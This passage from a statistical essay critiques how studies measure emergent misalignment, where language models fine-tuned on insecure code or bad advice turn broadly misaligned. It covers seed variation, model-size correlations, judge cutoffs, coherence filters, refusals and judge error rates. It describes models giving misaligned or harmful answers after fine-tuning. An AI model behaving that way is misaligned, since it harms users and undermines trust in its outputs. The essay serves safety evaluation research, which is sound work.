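Schreiber and Goldstein applied this idea to emergent misalignment across the largest range of models so far. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families. Two of the 12 are labelled base models, which have had no training as assistants. They trained one version of each open model on insecure code and one on secure code, with the same LoRA settings, 5,400 examples and 43 training steps. They then trained both versions again with a second seed.

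They measured misalignment with their 240 unfinished sentences, on a scale from 0 to 10 where 10 is fully aligned. The shift is the secure-code model's average score minus the insecure-code model's, so a positive number means insecure code did more harm. Comparing the two models removes the damage that any fine-tuning on code might do, but it also means that chance variation in either training run affects the shift.

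The original finding replicated in GPT-4o, but the effect was weaker. On the eight questions from the first paper, 7.5% of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2% of the secure-code model's. Betley and colleagues had found about 20% for their insecure-code model on the same questions. The lower rate could come from the training run, the judge or changes in OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

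The open models gave a mixed picture.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Shift, seed 100 | Shift, seed 200 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) | 3.74 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) | 1.12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) | 1.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) | 1.82 |
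| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 0.22 (p = 0.287) | 0.18 (p = 0.387) | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | 0.29 (p = 0.289) | 0.24 (p = 0.376) | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 (p = 0.274) | 0.28 (p = 0.265) | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 (p = 0.732) | 0.35 (p = 0.299) | 0.23 |
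| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 (p = 0.151) | −0.48 (p = 0.653) | −0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.07 (p = 0.853) | missing | 0.07 |

Schreiber and Goldstein call emergent misalignment consistent if the shift is significant with both seeds, and inconsistent if it is significant with only one. They found consistent misalignment in two models and inconsistent misalignment in three. They write that six others never showed the effect, but their main table lists seven. The seventh is Llama-3.1-8B, which has no alignment result for seed 200. Their summary therefore counts these six out of 11 models, but the two consistent models out of 12. The second Llama-3.1-8B run seems to exist, because the paper reports its scores on another benchmark.

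Basing these labels on the number of misaligned completions (those scoring below 3) instead of the average score did not change the label for any of the 23 combinations of model and seed.

### What the significance tests treat as independent

The p-values come from Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances. The test treats every completion as an independent observation, even though each sentence has three completions. This probably doesn't change the p-values much, because the design effect for three completions per sentence is small, and ignoring that both models completed the same 240 sentences shifts the p-values in the opposite direction.

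The number of completions in each test is a bigger puzzle. On a scale from 0 to 10 a standard deviation can't exceed 5, so with 720 completions per model the standard error of a difference can't exceed $5\sqrt{2/720} = 0.26$. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's first shift, 1.34, would then be at least five standard errors from zero. But its p-value of 0.205 implies a standard error of about 1.05, so at least one of the two models must have had fewer than 50 usable completions. A likely reason is that samples classed as code were excluded from the alignment scores, according to a note under the table. A base model just trained on thousands of programs might well finish a sentence with more code. If so, this model's shift is estimated from a small and unusual subset of its completions.

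Even with all 720 completions, the test would only show whether these two trained models differ, not whether another pair trained with the same recipe would.

### Significant with one seed and not with the other

A significant result with one seed and a non-significant one with the other doesn't show that the seeds gave different results. Llama-3.1-70B's first run just missed the 5% threshold, and its p-value implies a standard error of about 0.5. If the second run was about as noisy, the gap of 1.07 between the two shifts has a standard error of 0.72 and a p-value of about 0.14. The same calculation gives p-values of about 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and 0.07 for Qwen3-30B-Base. Noise in the completions could have produced the disagreement between seeds in all three "inconsistent" models.

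The two seeds disagree most clearly for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Schreiber and Goldstein put among the models with no effect. Its shift was 0.33 with one seed and −0.37 with the other. Both have standard errors of about 0.18, so the gap of 0.70 has a p-value of about 0.005. In the second run, the model trained on insecure code was significantly better aligned than the one trained on secure code. The "no effect" label only means that insecure code did no significant harm, so it hides this variation between runs.

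The labels also depend on the power of the tests. If every run of a recipe had exactly the same true shift and each test had a 50% chance of detecting it, half of the models would be labelled inconsistent, a quarter consistent and a quarter free of the effect. With 80% power, about a third would still be labelled inconsistent. Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-70B had almost the same first shift (1.02 and 0.99), but only Qwen's was significant, because its test was less noisy.

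### An interval from two runs

A better summary than a count of significant seeds is the average shift with an interval based on the spread between runs. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the average of 3.06 and 4.42 is 3.74. Their standard deviation is $1.36/\sqrt 2 = 0.96$, so the standard error of the average is 0.68. With only two runs, Student's t distribution replaces the usual 1.96 with 12.7, and the interval is

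$$3.74 \pm 12.7 \times 0.68, \quad \text{or about } -4.9 \text{ to } 12.4.$$

The largest possible shift on this scale is 10. A true average of −4.9 would seem implausible to anyone who saw two shifts of 3 and 4 points. The interval is this wide because two runs give almost no information about how much runs vary, and the formula allows for the possibility that these two were close by luck.

The other models can supply the missing information. Eleven of them have two seeds, and if runs vary by about the same amount for every model, their 11 gaps all estimate the same variance. Each gap $d_m$ between a model's two shifts contributes $d_m^2/2$, and the pooled variance is the average:

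$$s^2 = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{m=1}^{11}\frac{d_m^2}{2} = \frac{6.19}{22} = 0.28$$

The pooled standard deviation is therefore 0.53, and the standard error of a two-run average is 0.38. The pooled estimate has 11 degrees of freedom instead of one, so the t multiplier for a 95% interval falls from 12.7 to 2.20. The interval for DeepSeek-V3.1 becomes 2.9 to 4.6.

Every other two-run average gets the same margin of 0.83 points. The intervals for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (1.0 to 2.6), Llama-3.1-70B (0.7 to 2.4) and Qwen3-235B (0.3 to 1.9) all exclude zero. Two of the models labelled inconsistent have larger average shifts than one of the two labelled consistent. GPT-OSS-20B's interval is entirely negative, which would mean that insecure code made it safer than secure code did. That is hard to believe, and the model's large p-values suggest that its scores came from few completions, so the pooled standard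 error is probably too small for it.

Pooling can mislead because runs may vary more for some models than for others. The pooled standard deviation is 0.66 among the five models with at least one significant positive shift and 0.39 among the other six. Using only the first group widens DeepSeek-V3.1's interval to about 2.5 to 4.9, which is still entirely above zero. Seed 200 also gave the larger shift in eight of the 11 models. If the seed put the examples in the same order for every model, and that order happened to be more damaging, the 11 gaps between seeds aren't fully independent and the pooled variance is less certain than the calculation implies. A hierarchical model could let the variance differ between models while still sharing information among them.

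### Does misalignment grow with model size?

Schreiber and Goldstein's main claim about models in general is that larger ones shift more. The correlation between parameter count and average shift was 0.67 over 13 models (p = 0.012). With so few models, the standard 95% interval for that correlation is 0.19 to 0.89, so the true relationship could be weak or very strong. Recalculating the correlation from their table, with GPT-4o added at a shift of 2.38 and an estimated 200 billion parameters, gives 0.79, or 0.75 if size is on a logarithmic scale. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Its figures for GPT-4o don't quite agree either, since 13.4 points on a percentage scale should be 1.34 on a ten-point scale, not 2.38. Using 1.34 raises the recalculated correlation to 0.83, further from the reported 0.67.

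More seeds would barely reduce the uncertainty, because the averages vary between models with a standard deviation of about 1.25 points, much more than the 0.38 points of noise in each two-run average. The uncertainty comes from having only 13 models, and these are not all independent, since DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version share a size and most of their training. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, could be driving the result. Dropping both leaves 0.68 on the recalculated figures, and dropping the DeepSeek base model as well leaves 0.51, which is not significant for ten models.

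Larger models also shifted more within some families, where differences between developers can't be the explanation. Qwen's average shifts rise from 0.00 at 4 billion parameters to 1.12 at 235 billion, and the larger GPT-OSS model shifted more than the smaller one. But the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models had shifts of 1.53 and −0.02, so size can't be the only factor. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became more misaligned, and the correlation with size was 0.90. This second test of the recipe is useful, but it uses the same 12 models, so any peculiarity in the choice of models affects both results.

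Their claim that consistent misalignment appears only above 200 billion parameters is harder to defend. It depends on the two-seed rule, and Llama-3.1-70B has a clear shift once the variance is pooled. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment fell in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B after training on insecure code. That fits the threshold, but the study included no small models for comparison. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% of the time after training on the same code presented as educational. Fine-tuning changed that model, but the insecure intent of the data didn't add to the misalignment rate. Kaczér and colleagues did find a higher rate after insecure code than after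 secure code in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with one run of each.

Schreiber and Goldstein also report that models with better initial alignment lost more of it when trained on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60 and a p-value of 0.002. That p-value fits about 23 data points, one for each combination of model and seed. Both runs of a model start from the same initial alignment, so they are not two independent tests of whether it matters. With 12 data points, one per model, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.04. Schreiber and Goldstein found no such relationship for the difference between insecure and secure training, and suggest that well-aligned models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

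### Three runs of the laboratory's recipe

Suppose the invented laboratory repeats its training run twice and asks each new model the same eight questions, 100 times each. The original model gave 24 misaligned answers out of 800 (3%), and the new models give 8 (1%) and 48 (6%). Pooling all 2,400 answers as if they came from one model gives a rate of 3.3%, with a Wilson interval of 2.7% to 4.1%. The rates of 1% and 6% both lie outside that interval.

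Treating the three runs as three observations gives the same average. Their standard deviation is 2.5 points, the standard error is 1.45, and the multiplier for three runs is 4.30, so the interval is −2.9% to 9.6%. This is about the right width but too low, because it includes negative rates, which are impossible. The calculation assumes a bell curve, which is symmetric, but a rate near zero can fall by only a few points and rise by many.

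The log-odds scale removes the boundary. The three runs become −3.48, −4.60 and −2.75, with an average of −3.61 and a standard deviation of 0.93. The interval on this scale is

$$-3.61 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{0.93}{\sqrt 3}, \quad \text{or } -5.91 \text{ to } -1.30,$$

which converts back to 0.3% to 21%, with a centre of 2.6%. This centre is the rate of a typical run, which is a little lower than the average rate. A run with no misaligned answers at all would break the calculation, and the laboratory would then need a mixed-effects logistic regression, which works from the counts.

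With 800 answers per run, sampling answers contributes only about 0.4 squared points to the observed variance of 6.3.

### How many runs to train

The next table lists what the laboratory would gain from more runs if the spread on the log-odds scale stayed at 0.93. The last column shows the smallest p-value an exact rank test can give when the laboratory also trains the same number of control models.

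| Runs | Multiplier | Interval for the typical rate | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | under 0.01% to 99% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.3% to 21% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.8% to 7.9% | 0.008 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 1.4% to 5.0% | 0.00001 |

Going from two runs to three helps most, and going from three to five still cuts the upper limit by more than half. With three runs per arm, the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, as the last column shows and *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out. That value means every run of one method beat every run of the other, so readers should not mistake it for a failure to find an effect.

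Comparing two recipes with 80% power takes about $15.7\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$ runs of each, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs on the log-odds scale and $\delta$ is the true difference between the recipes on that scale. For $\sigma = 0.93$, after a small correction for using Student's t, detecting odds three times as high takes about a dozen runs of each recipe, and detecting odds ten times as high takes about four. These numbers are a rough guide, because a standard deviation estimated from three runs is very uncertain.

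Training more models usually strengthens a claim about the recipe more than sampling more answers does. If the laboratory spread its 2,400 answers over 12 runs of 200 answers each, its standard error would fall from 1.45 points to about 0.8. The extra training doesn't always take long. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a study of emergent misalignment with small models, reports that each fine-tuning run took 20 to 75 minutes on one GPU. Every run used seed 42, and ten seeds for one dataset and model would have taken between three and 13 hours. A 671-billion-parameter model needs much more computation, and estimating the spread between runs from smaller models may be the only practical option.

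Groups that repeat their training at all often use three seeds. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with harmless chat data in different proportions and trained three models for each mixture. When they asked for answers in the form of a Python string, misalignment rose overall with the share of insecure code. But on the question about what the model would wish for, it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. To check this, they trained six models instead of three at three of the proportions. The 95% bootstrap intervals for the peak and the trough still did not overlap, and they conclude that the pattern isn't noise.

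This is the right kind of check, but how much it shows depends on whether the bootstrap resampled answers or whole models. If it resampled answers from the six models, the intervals leave out the variation between runs. If it resampled whole models, six runs allow only 462 different resamples, and intervals from so few groups are usually too narrow. The peak and the trough were also chosen after the curve had been examined.

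Running more seeds shows the shape of the distribution of results as well as its average. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates all the model's weights, on classifying unsafe prompts, with 15 seeds each. LoRA scored lower in one comparison. To check whether a few bad runs explained the gap, the researchers dropped the best and worst fifth of the seeds, and most of the gap remained. Ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst full fine-tuning run. The same question matters for misalignment because a recipe that makes every model slightly worse calls for a different response from one that occasionally produces a bad model, and three runs are too few to distinguish the two.

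Using the same seed for the suspect model and its control doesn't remove the need for more runs. Domingues and colleagues used a shared seed and argue that a difference between the two models therefore can't come from training randomness. In the LoRA comparison, both methods shared each seed's starting point and data order, yet their scores had a correlation of −0.36 across seeds, so pairing the runs widened the interval. Pairing works when the two methods share more than a seed. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) applied two ways of merging adapters to the same trained adapters. On one benchmark, each method's score varied by about three points across three seeds, but the difference between them had a standard deviation of 0.4. A model trained on insecure code and a control trained on secure code share neither their data nor their adapters, so there is little reason to expect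 their random variation to cancel.

Part of the laboratory's spread from 1% to 6% may also come from using only eight questions, since a short list can make runs look more different than they are. To find out, the laboratory would have to ask the same three models a longer list of questions.

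## Experiments that re-score the same answers: cutoffs, incoherent text and refusals

The invented laboratory could get a figure other than 3% from the same 800 answers. The rate depends on which judge reads them, how the laboratory turns the judge's output into a score, where it sets the two cutoffs, and which answers it counts. Because the answers already exist, researchers can vary one of these choices at a time and see exactly how the rate changes.

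### Whether a score of exactly 30 counts

Gupta and colleagues re-scored the same answers from three models. Kaczér and colleagues had trained the first on bad legal advice. The other two were the models trained on harmless data, one on unpopular tastes and the other on scatological exchanges. Gupta and colleagues compared the judge's single most likely score with its probability-weighted average score. They also compared counting only scores below 30 as misaligned with counting scores of 30 or below. For two of the models, they compared different judges as well.

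| Training data | Judge | Score used | Below 30 | 30 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad legal advice | GPT-4o mini | Most likely | 26.87% | 42.00% |
| Bad legal advice | GPT-4o mini | Weighted | 32.71% | 32.71% |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-4o mini | Most likely | 3.72% | 9.62% |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-4o mini | Weighted | 5.88% | 5.88% |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-5 mini | Single score | 8.02% | 12.87% |
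| Scatological | GPT-4o mini | Most likely | 3.15% | 6.78% |
| Scatological | GPT-4o mini | Weighted | 4.52% | 4.52% |
| Scatological | GPT-5 mini | Single score | 5.18% | 7.18% |

The legal-advice model's misalignment rate was 26.87% when a score of 30 did not count as misaligned and 42.00% when it did. GPT-4o mini must therefore have given exactly 30 to about 15% of the coherent answers. For the model trained on unpopular tastes, 5.9% of answers scored exactly 30, more than the 3.7% that scored below 30. Judges seem to give round scores more often than others, so many answers can fall exactly on a round-number cutoff.

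Weighted averages remove the tie because they hardly ever equal exactly 30. If the judge's most likely score is 30 but it also gives some probability to 20 and 40, the average will be something like 28.4 or 31.7. For all three models, the weighted rate lies 37% to 39% of the way from the lower figure to the higher one, as if a little over a third of the answers at 30 had dropped below the cutoff. But those answers probably still score close to 30, so moving the cutoff to 27 or 33 could reclassify many of them.

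Domingues and colleagues recalculated their results with alignment cutoffs of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 and coherence cutoffs of 30, 50 and 70. Across the 15 combinations, the ranking of their eight models never changed by more than one swap between neighbours. Each model's average shift was also fairly stable, with a standard deviation across the combinations of 3 to 12% of its mean, apart from one model that had barely shifted. These results varied much less than the legal-advice model's rate, which jumped from 27% to 42%. One likely reason is that they used weighted scores and a separate rubric for each behaviour, which probably leaves fewer answers in the middle of the scale. Averaging over 13 datasets also smooths out changes that would be visible in a single model's rate. The check therefore supports their ranking, but a rate of 3% for one model might still double if the cutoff moved from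 30 to 40.

Changing the judge also had a large effect. With scores below 30 counted as misaligned, the unpopular-tastes model's misalignment rate was 8.02% with GPT-5 mini as judge and 3.72% with GPT-4o mini. Both rates fall outside the Wilson interval for 54 out of 918, which is 4.5% to 7.6%. That interval accounts for how the model's answers would vary if it were asked again, but the two judges scored the same answers.

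The unpopular-tastes model had a higher rate than the scatological model in every version, but the gap ranged from 0.6 to 5.7 points. Gupta and colleagues conclude that absolute percentages are "not portable across studies using different evaluators" and recommend treating them as relative measures. The variation in the gap suggests that relative comparisons also depend on the judge, though less than absolute percentages do.

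Weighted scores might have narrowed the gap between the judges, but OpenAI's interface doesn't return the probabilities for GPT-5 mini. Domingues and colleagues had the same problem when choosing judges. GPT-6 Astra returned no probabilities, and several GPT-5 versions returned them for only the five most likely words, compared with twenty for older models. They chose GPT-4.1 mini and an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, and averaged the two judges' shifts. The two judges ranked all eight models identically, and their average shifts differed by at most 0.028.

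Researchers who want a newer judge can instead draw several scores for each answer and average them. Liu and colleagues drew two alignment scores per answer from Claude Opus 4.8. Averages of two scores would still often tie at a round number, but averages of ten would do so much less often.

### A share below a cutoff and an average score

Averaging the alignment scores requires no cutoff, and Schreiber and Goldstein, as well as Zhang and colleagues, used averages for their main comparisons. But the average score and the share of answers classed as misaligned can give very different impressions of the same answers.

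Suppose every answer from the original model scored 90. After fine-tuning, 24 answers score 10 and the other 776 still score 90. The share below 30 is 3%, and the average falls to 87.6. The average would be the same if all 800 answers had lost 2.4 points, but then the share below 30 would be zero. We therefore can't tell from the average alone whether a model occasionally recommends violence or is a little less polite.

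The share of answers scoring below 30 treats a score of 29 the same as a score of 0, and doesn't change when an answer falls from 95 to 35. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 85 and a standard deviation of 15, and fine-tuning lowers all of them by 5 points. The share below 30 rises from about 0.01% to 0.04%, a change that a sample of 800 answers would almost certainly not reveal. The average of those 800 scores has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so a 5-point fall would be obvious.

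For rare, extreme answers, the share is usually the more sensitive measure. In the first example, both the rise in the share and the fall in the average are about five standard errors. If the harmless answers' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the fall in the average would be only about 3.3 standard errors, because that variation adds noise to the average without affecting the share.

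The average also treats a drop from 95 to 85 as being as bad as one from 35 to 25. The rubric doesn't justify this, since it describes only the two ends of the alignment scale. Gupta and colleagues recommend reporting the full distribution of outcomes, which would let readers calculate either summary. A histogram of 800 scores takes little space and would also show whether many answers score at the cutoff.

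### The answers that the coherence filter drops

The filter dropped 282 of the 1,200 answers from the model trained on unpopular tastes. The model's 54 misaligned answers are 5.9% of the coherent ones, which estimates the probability that a coherent answer is misaligned. They are 4.5% of all 1,200, which estimates the probability that an answer is both coherent and misaligned.

Neither figure is the probability that any answer is misaligned, since that also depends on the 282 dropped answers. In the best case none of them was misaligned, and in the worst case all of them were:

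$$\frac{54}{1200} = 4.5\% \;\le\; \text{rate over all answers} \;\le\; \frac{54+282}{1200} = 28\%$$

The filter removed 161 of the scatological model's answers, so its misalignment rate over all answers could be anywhere from 3.9% to 17.3%. This range lies almost entirely inside the other model's, so which model was more misaligned over all its answers can't be determined from the published counts. Sampling noise would widen both ranges.

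These bounds are deliberately pessimistic, and a judge can often narrow them by also scoring the alignment of rambling answers. Liu and colleagues calculated their main results with and without the coherence filter. With the filter, the gap between harmful examples presented as demonstrations and as documents was 30.0 points for finance and 31.6 for sports. Without it, the gap was 34.4 and 33.4. The filter had therefore removed more low-scoring answers from the demonstration condition than from the document condition, which made the reported effect somewhat too small.

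The filter is a problem for comparisons because fine-tuning changes coherence. In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, the share of coherent answers fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 23 for Ministral-3-14B. It fell by 11 to 17 points for four other models and by less than one point for the last two. Comparing rates among coherent answers therefore means comparing nearly all of the original model's answers with a selected subset of the fine-tuned model's answers.

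The next table shows how this selection can create or hide a difference. Each invented model gives 800 answers.

| Model | Coherent answers | Misaligned and coherent | Misaligned but dropped | Rate among coherent answers | Rate with dropped answers as zeros | Rate over all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | 800 | 24 | 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Model A | 400 | 24 | 0 | 6.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
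| Model B | 600 | 18 | 42 | 3.0% | 2.3% | 7.5% |

Model A gives no more misaligned answers than the comparison model, but half of its harmless answers are incoherent, so its misalignment rate among coherent answers doubles. Model B gives two and a half times as many misaligned answers as the comparison model, but the filter drops most of them because they ramble, and its rate among coherent answers is the same as the comparison model's.

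Selection can also change the mix of questions. Suppose all 24 misaligned answers in the laboratory's example came from the gender-roles question, and a longer training run made half the answers to each of the other seven questions incoherent. The pooled rate would rise from 3% (24/800) to 5.3% (24/450) because the gender-roles question would make up a larger share of the surviving answers. The laboratory can prevent this by averaging the eight per-question rates, which gives 3% both times. Averaging doesn't help if the filter drops misaligned and aligned answers to the same question at different rates.

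Domingues and colleagues checked for some of this by recalculating every shift using only the items they could score for both the original and the fine-tuned model. The new shifts had a correlation of 1.00 with the old ones, which is strong evidence that their results were not caused by differences in which items were scored for each model. However, the check leaves out items that one model never answered coherently, and a high correlation doesn't by itself show that the shifts were the same size.

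### Counting dropped answers as zeros

Liu and colleagues counted incoherent answers as not misaligned instead of excluding them, so the denominator did not shift between models. This protects against the false alarm in model A's case. They also reported the rate among scored answers as a check.

However, incoherence then looks like good behaviour. Suppose the laboratory tries to repair its model with more training, and the repaired model gives 800 answers, of which only 80 are coherent and none of those is misaligned. The rate among coherent answers has fallen from 3% to 0%, but with only 80 answers the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%, so the drop does not establish a recovery. Counting the other 720 answers as zeros lowers that upper limit to about 0.4%, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The worst-case bounds are 0% and 90%, and the sensible conclusion is that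 the repair broke the model.

Some published findings of no effect need similar caution. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the fixed versions of Qwen and Mistral showed no consistent rise in misalignment, even with 128 harmful examples in the prompt, but most of these models refused or became incoherent. In Gemini, the effect of the finance examples weakened in longer prompts as refusals increased. These results are good evidence that the models didn't follow the reckless advice, but weaker evidence about whether they would have stayed aligned if they had answered normally.

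Reporting the share of coherent answers next to the rate makes such cases easy to spot. The laboratory could also decide in advance not to interpret a rate if fewer than, say, 80% of the answers are coherent.

Gupta and colleagues and Domingues and colleagues kept answers with coherence scores above 50, whereas Liu and colleagues also kept answers that scored exactly 50. This difference could matter because the scoring instructions in the first two studies describe a 50 as an answer that "kind of makes sense" but seems confused, so a judge is likely to give that score often.

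The judge may also drop good answers if it lacks context. Domingues and colleagues used some sycophancy items that end with the user doubting the model's earlier answer. Without the earlier conversation, the judge could label a short, reasonable reply as incoherent. Adding the conversation improved the coherence scores.

### Refusals, code and off-topic answers

A refusal is coherent but may contain nothing to score for alignment, so the usual judge has a code word for clear refusals. The judge that Gupta and colleagues used is instructed to give a number when unsure, because the most important thing is not to miss harmful cases. A refusal marked with the code word can't count as misaligned, but it still belongs in the denominator if that includes all coherent answers.

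Weighted scores make refusals harder to identify, because the judge may split its probability between the code word for a refusal and several numbers. If it gives 90% to "refusal" and 10% to various low numbers, averaging only the numbers would count a refusal as a misaligned answer. Domingues and colleagues treat an answer as a refusal whenever the code word has more probability than all the numbers together.

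They then count refusals differently depending on the behaviour. For dangerous content, weapons, abusive content and anti-human sentiment, refusing is the aligned response, so refusals stay in the denominator. For hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, the judge compares each answer with a reference, and a refusal contains nothing to compare, so they exclude refusals from those rates.

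Whether refusals are counted as aligned or excluded can determine whether fine-tuning appears to have an effect. Suppose two models receive the same 100 requests for dangerous information. The original model refuses 90 and answers 10, and five of those answers are harmful. The fine-tuned model answers all 100, and 50 of its answers are harmful. If refusals count as aligned, the harmful rate rises from 5% to 50%. If they are excluded, the rate is 50% for both models.

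The first calculation is the right one for a company worried about harmful output. But a model can stop refusing without acquiring a new character, and Domingues and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from weakened refusals. The average change in refusal rate they report ranged from a fall of 6.3 points for Ministral-3-14B to a rise of 3.8 points for Gemma-3-4B, so refusals alone probably don't explain the much larger shifts in most behaviours.

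Excluding refusals, like excluding incoherent answers, can mean that the two models are scored on different questions. If the original model refused the 30 most difficult questions and the fine-tuned model attempted all of them, the fine-tuned model would be scored on a harder set.

A good answer can also be mistaken for a refusal. In the discrimination items, the correct response is that the scenario doesn't provide enough information. The judge's instructions state twice that this response should score 100 and isn't a refusal. Classing it as a refusal would remove the best answers from the denominator and make the model look more prejudiced.

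Models fine-tuned on programming examples sometimes answer ordinary questions with code. Suppose 200 of the laboratory's 800 answers were Python programs, and 24 of the others were misaligned. The misalignment rate would be 3% of all answers, or 4% with the programs excluded. Excluding them makes sense for studying how the model talks to people, but it can leave few answers to compare, as apparently happened with one of Schreiber and Goldstein's base models.

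The standard scoring instructions are least clear about fluent answers to the wrong question. The judge rates how coherent an answer is "in the context of the question", which suggests that an off-topic answer should get a low score and be dropped, but a completely incorrect answer can still score 100. Two judges could reasonably disagree about whether a polished business plan is a coherent reply to a question about boredom, and a model trained on financial advice might produce many such replies.

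### What judge errors do to a low rate

All these choices rely on the judge scoring each answer correctly. To check their judge, Liu and colleagues had people label 320 answers without knowing which condition each came from. If the human labels are correct, the judge's sensitivity (the share of misaligned answers it flags) was 0.851 and its specificity (the share of other answers it does not flag) was 0.989.

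If the true rate is $\theta$, the judge will report on average

$$r = \text{Se}\,\theta + (1-\text{Sp})(1-\theta),$$

where Se is the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The first term is the misaligned answers that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. For a true rate of 1%, the two terms are 0.85% and 1.09%, so the judge reports about 1.9%.

| True rate | Rate the judge reports | False alarms among flagged answers |
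|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 93% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 56% |
| 3% | 3.6% | 29% |
| 6.9% | 6.9% | 15% |
| 30% | 26.3% | 3% |

This judge overstates rates below about 7% and understates higher ones. When Liu and colleagues used demonstrations of bad financial advice, human raters labeled 31.3% of the answers misaligned. The judge flagged 27.5%, almost exactly the rate the formula predicts. Errors that slightly lower a measured rate of 30% can nearly double a rate of 1%, because at low rates almost all the answers are harmless and the judge can wrongly flag any of them.

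For the same reason, specificity matters far more than sensitivity when misalignment is rare. If the true rate is 1%, raising the sensitivity from 0.85 to 1 would change the reported rate by 0.15 points, but lowering the specificity from 0.989 to 0.979 would add about one point. Instructions that urge a judge not to miss any harmful answer probably make it less accurate at measuring a low rate.

### Correcting the rate, and how uncertain the correction is

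Solving the formula for $\theta$ gives a correction that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{r + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

If the laboratory's judge were as accurate as this one, the corrected rate would be $(0.03 - 0.011)/0.84$, or 2.3%. If the judge flags fewer than 1.1% of answers, the corrected rate is negative, and researchers usually report zero.

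The corrected rate is less certain than the original one because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. The published figures are consistent with a judge that caught 40 of 47 misaligned answers and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 273. With only three false alarms, the Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate is wide, from 0.4% to 3.2%. At the upper end, false alarms alone would account for the laboratory's entire 3% rate.

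The standard error of the corrected rate combines the three sources of uncertainty:

$$\text{SE}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sqrt{\text{Var}(r) + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\text{Var}(\text{Sp}) + \hat\theta^2\,\text{Var}(\text{Se})}}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}$$

In squared percentage points, the three terms under the root are 0.36 for the 800 answers, 0.38 for the specificity and 0.01 for the sensitivity. The standard error is therefore about 1.0 point, compared with 0.6 before the correction, and the 95% interval is roughly 0.2% to 4.3%. This calculation still assumes that the 800 answers are independent, and the normal approximation is poor this close to zero. Resampling both the answers and the human labels would be better.

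Even with unlimited answers from the model, uncertainty about the judge would keep the standard error at about 0.75 points. Getting the specificity's contribution down to 0.2 points would require human labels for about 3,700 harmless answers.

Comparing two models cancels the judge's false alarms if its error rates are the same for both, though the measured difference is still 16% too small ($0.851 + 0.989 - 1 = 0.84$). But the error rates may differ between models. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, the judge flagged none of the answers from the document condition, so all three false alarms must have come from the demonstration condition. Three is too few to prove a difference, but fine-tuned models often have an unusual style, and Hao and Andrews's fiction model shows how a judge can mistake strange prose for misalignment. The safest approach is to audit each model's answers separately.

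The judge's sensitivity can also vary between experiments. A second audit by Liu and colleagues covered 80 answers from their later experiments, including some close to the cutoff. One independent rater agreed with all 14 of the judge's flags but found 20 misaligned answers that the judge had missed. The judge therefore caught 41% of the misaligned answers in this sample, less than half the share it caught in the first audit.

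### Why an audit enriched with flagged answers needs reweighting

The 41% can't be read as the judge's overall sensitivity, because the audit deliberately included difficult cases. Choosing such cases is reasonable because if only 3% of answers are misaligned, a random sample of 100 would contain about three, too few to measure sensitivity. But to estimate overall sensitivity, researchers then have to weight each audited answer by the number of answers it represents.

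Suppose a person checks all 24 flagged answers and a random 24 of the 776 others, and finds that 16 of the flagged answers and one of the unflagged answers are misaligned. In this audit, the judge flagged 16 of the 17 misaligned answers (94% sensitivity) and correctly passed 23 of the 31 harmless ones (74% specificity).

Both figures are badly wrong for the full set. Each unflagged answer in the audit represents $776/24$, or about 32, unflagged answers in the full set, so the one miss represents about 32 misaligned answers. The total is then about 48 misaligned answers instead of 17. The sensitivity is $16/48$, or 33%, and the specificity is 98.9%. The estimated rate of misaligned answers is 6%, twice the judge's rate.

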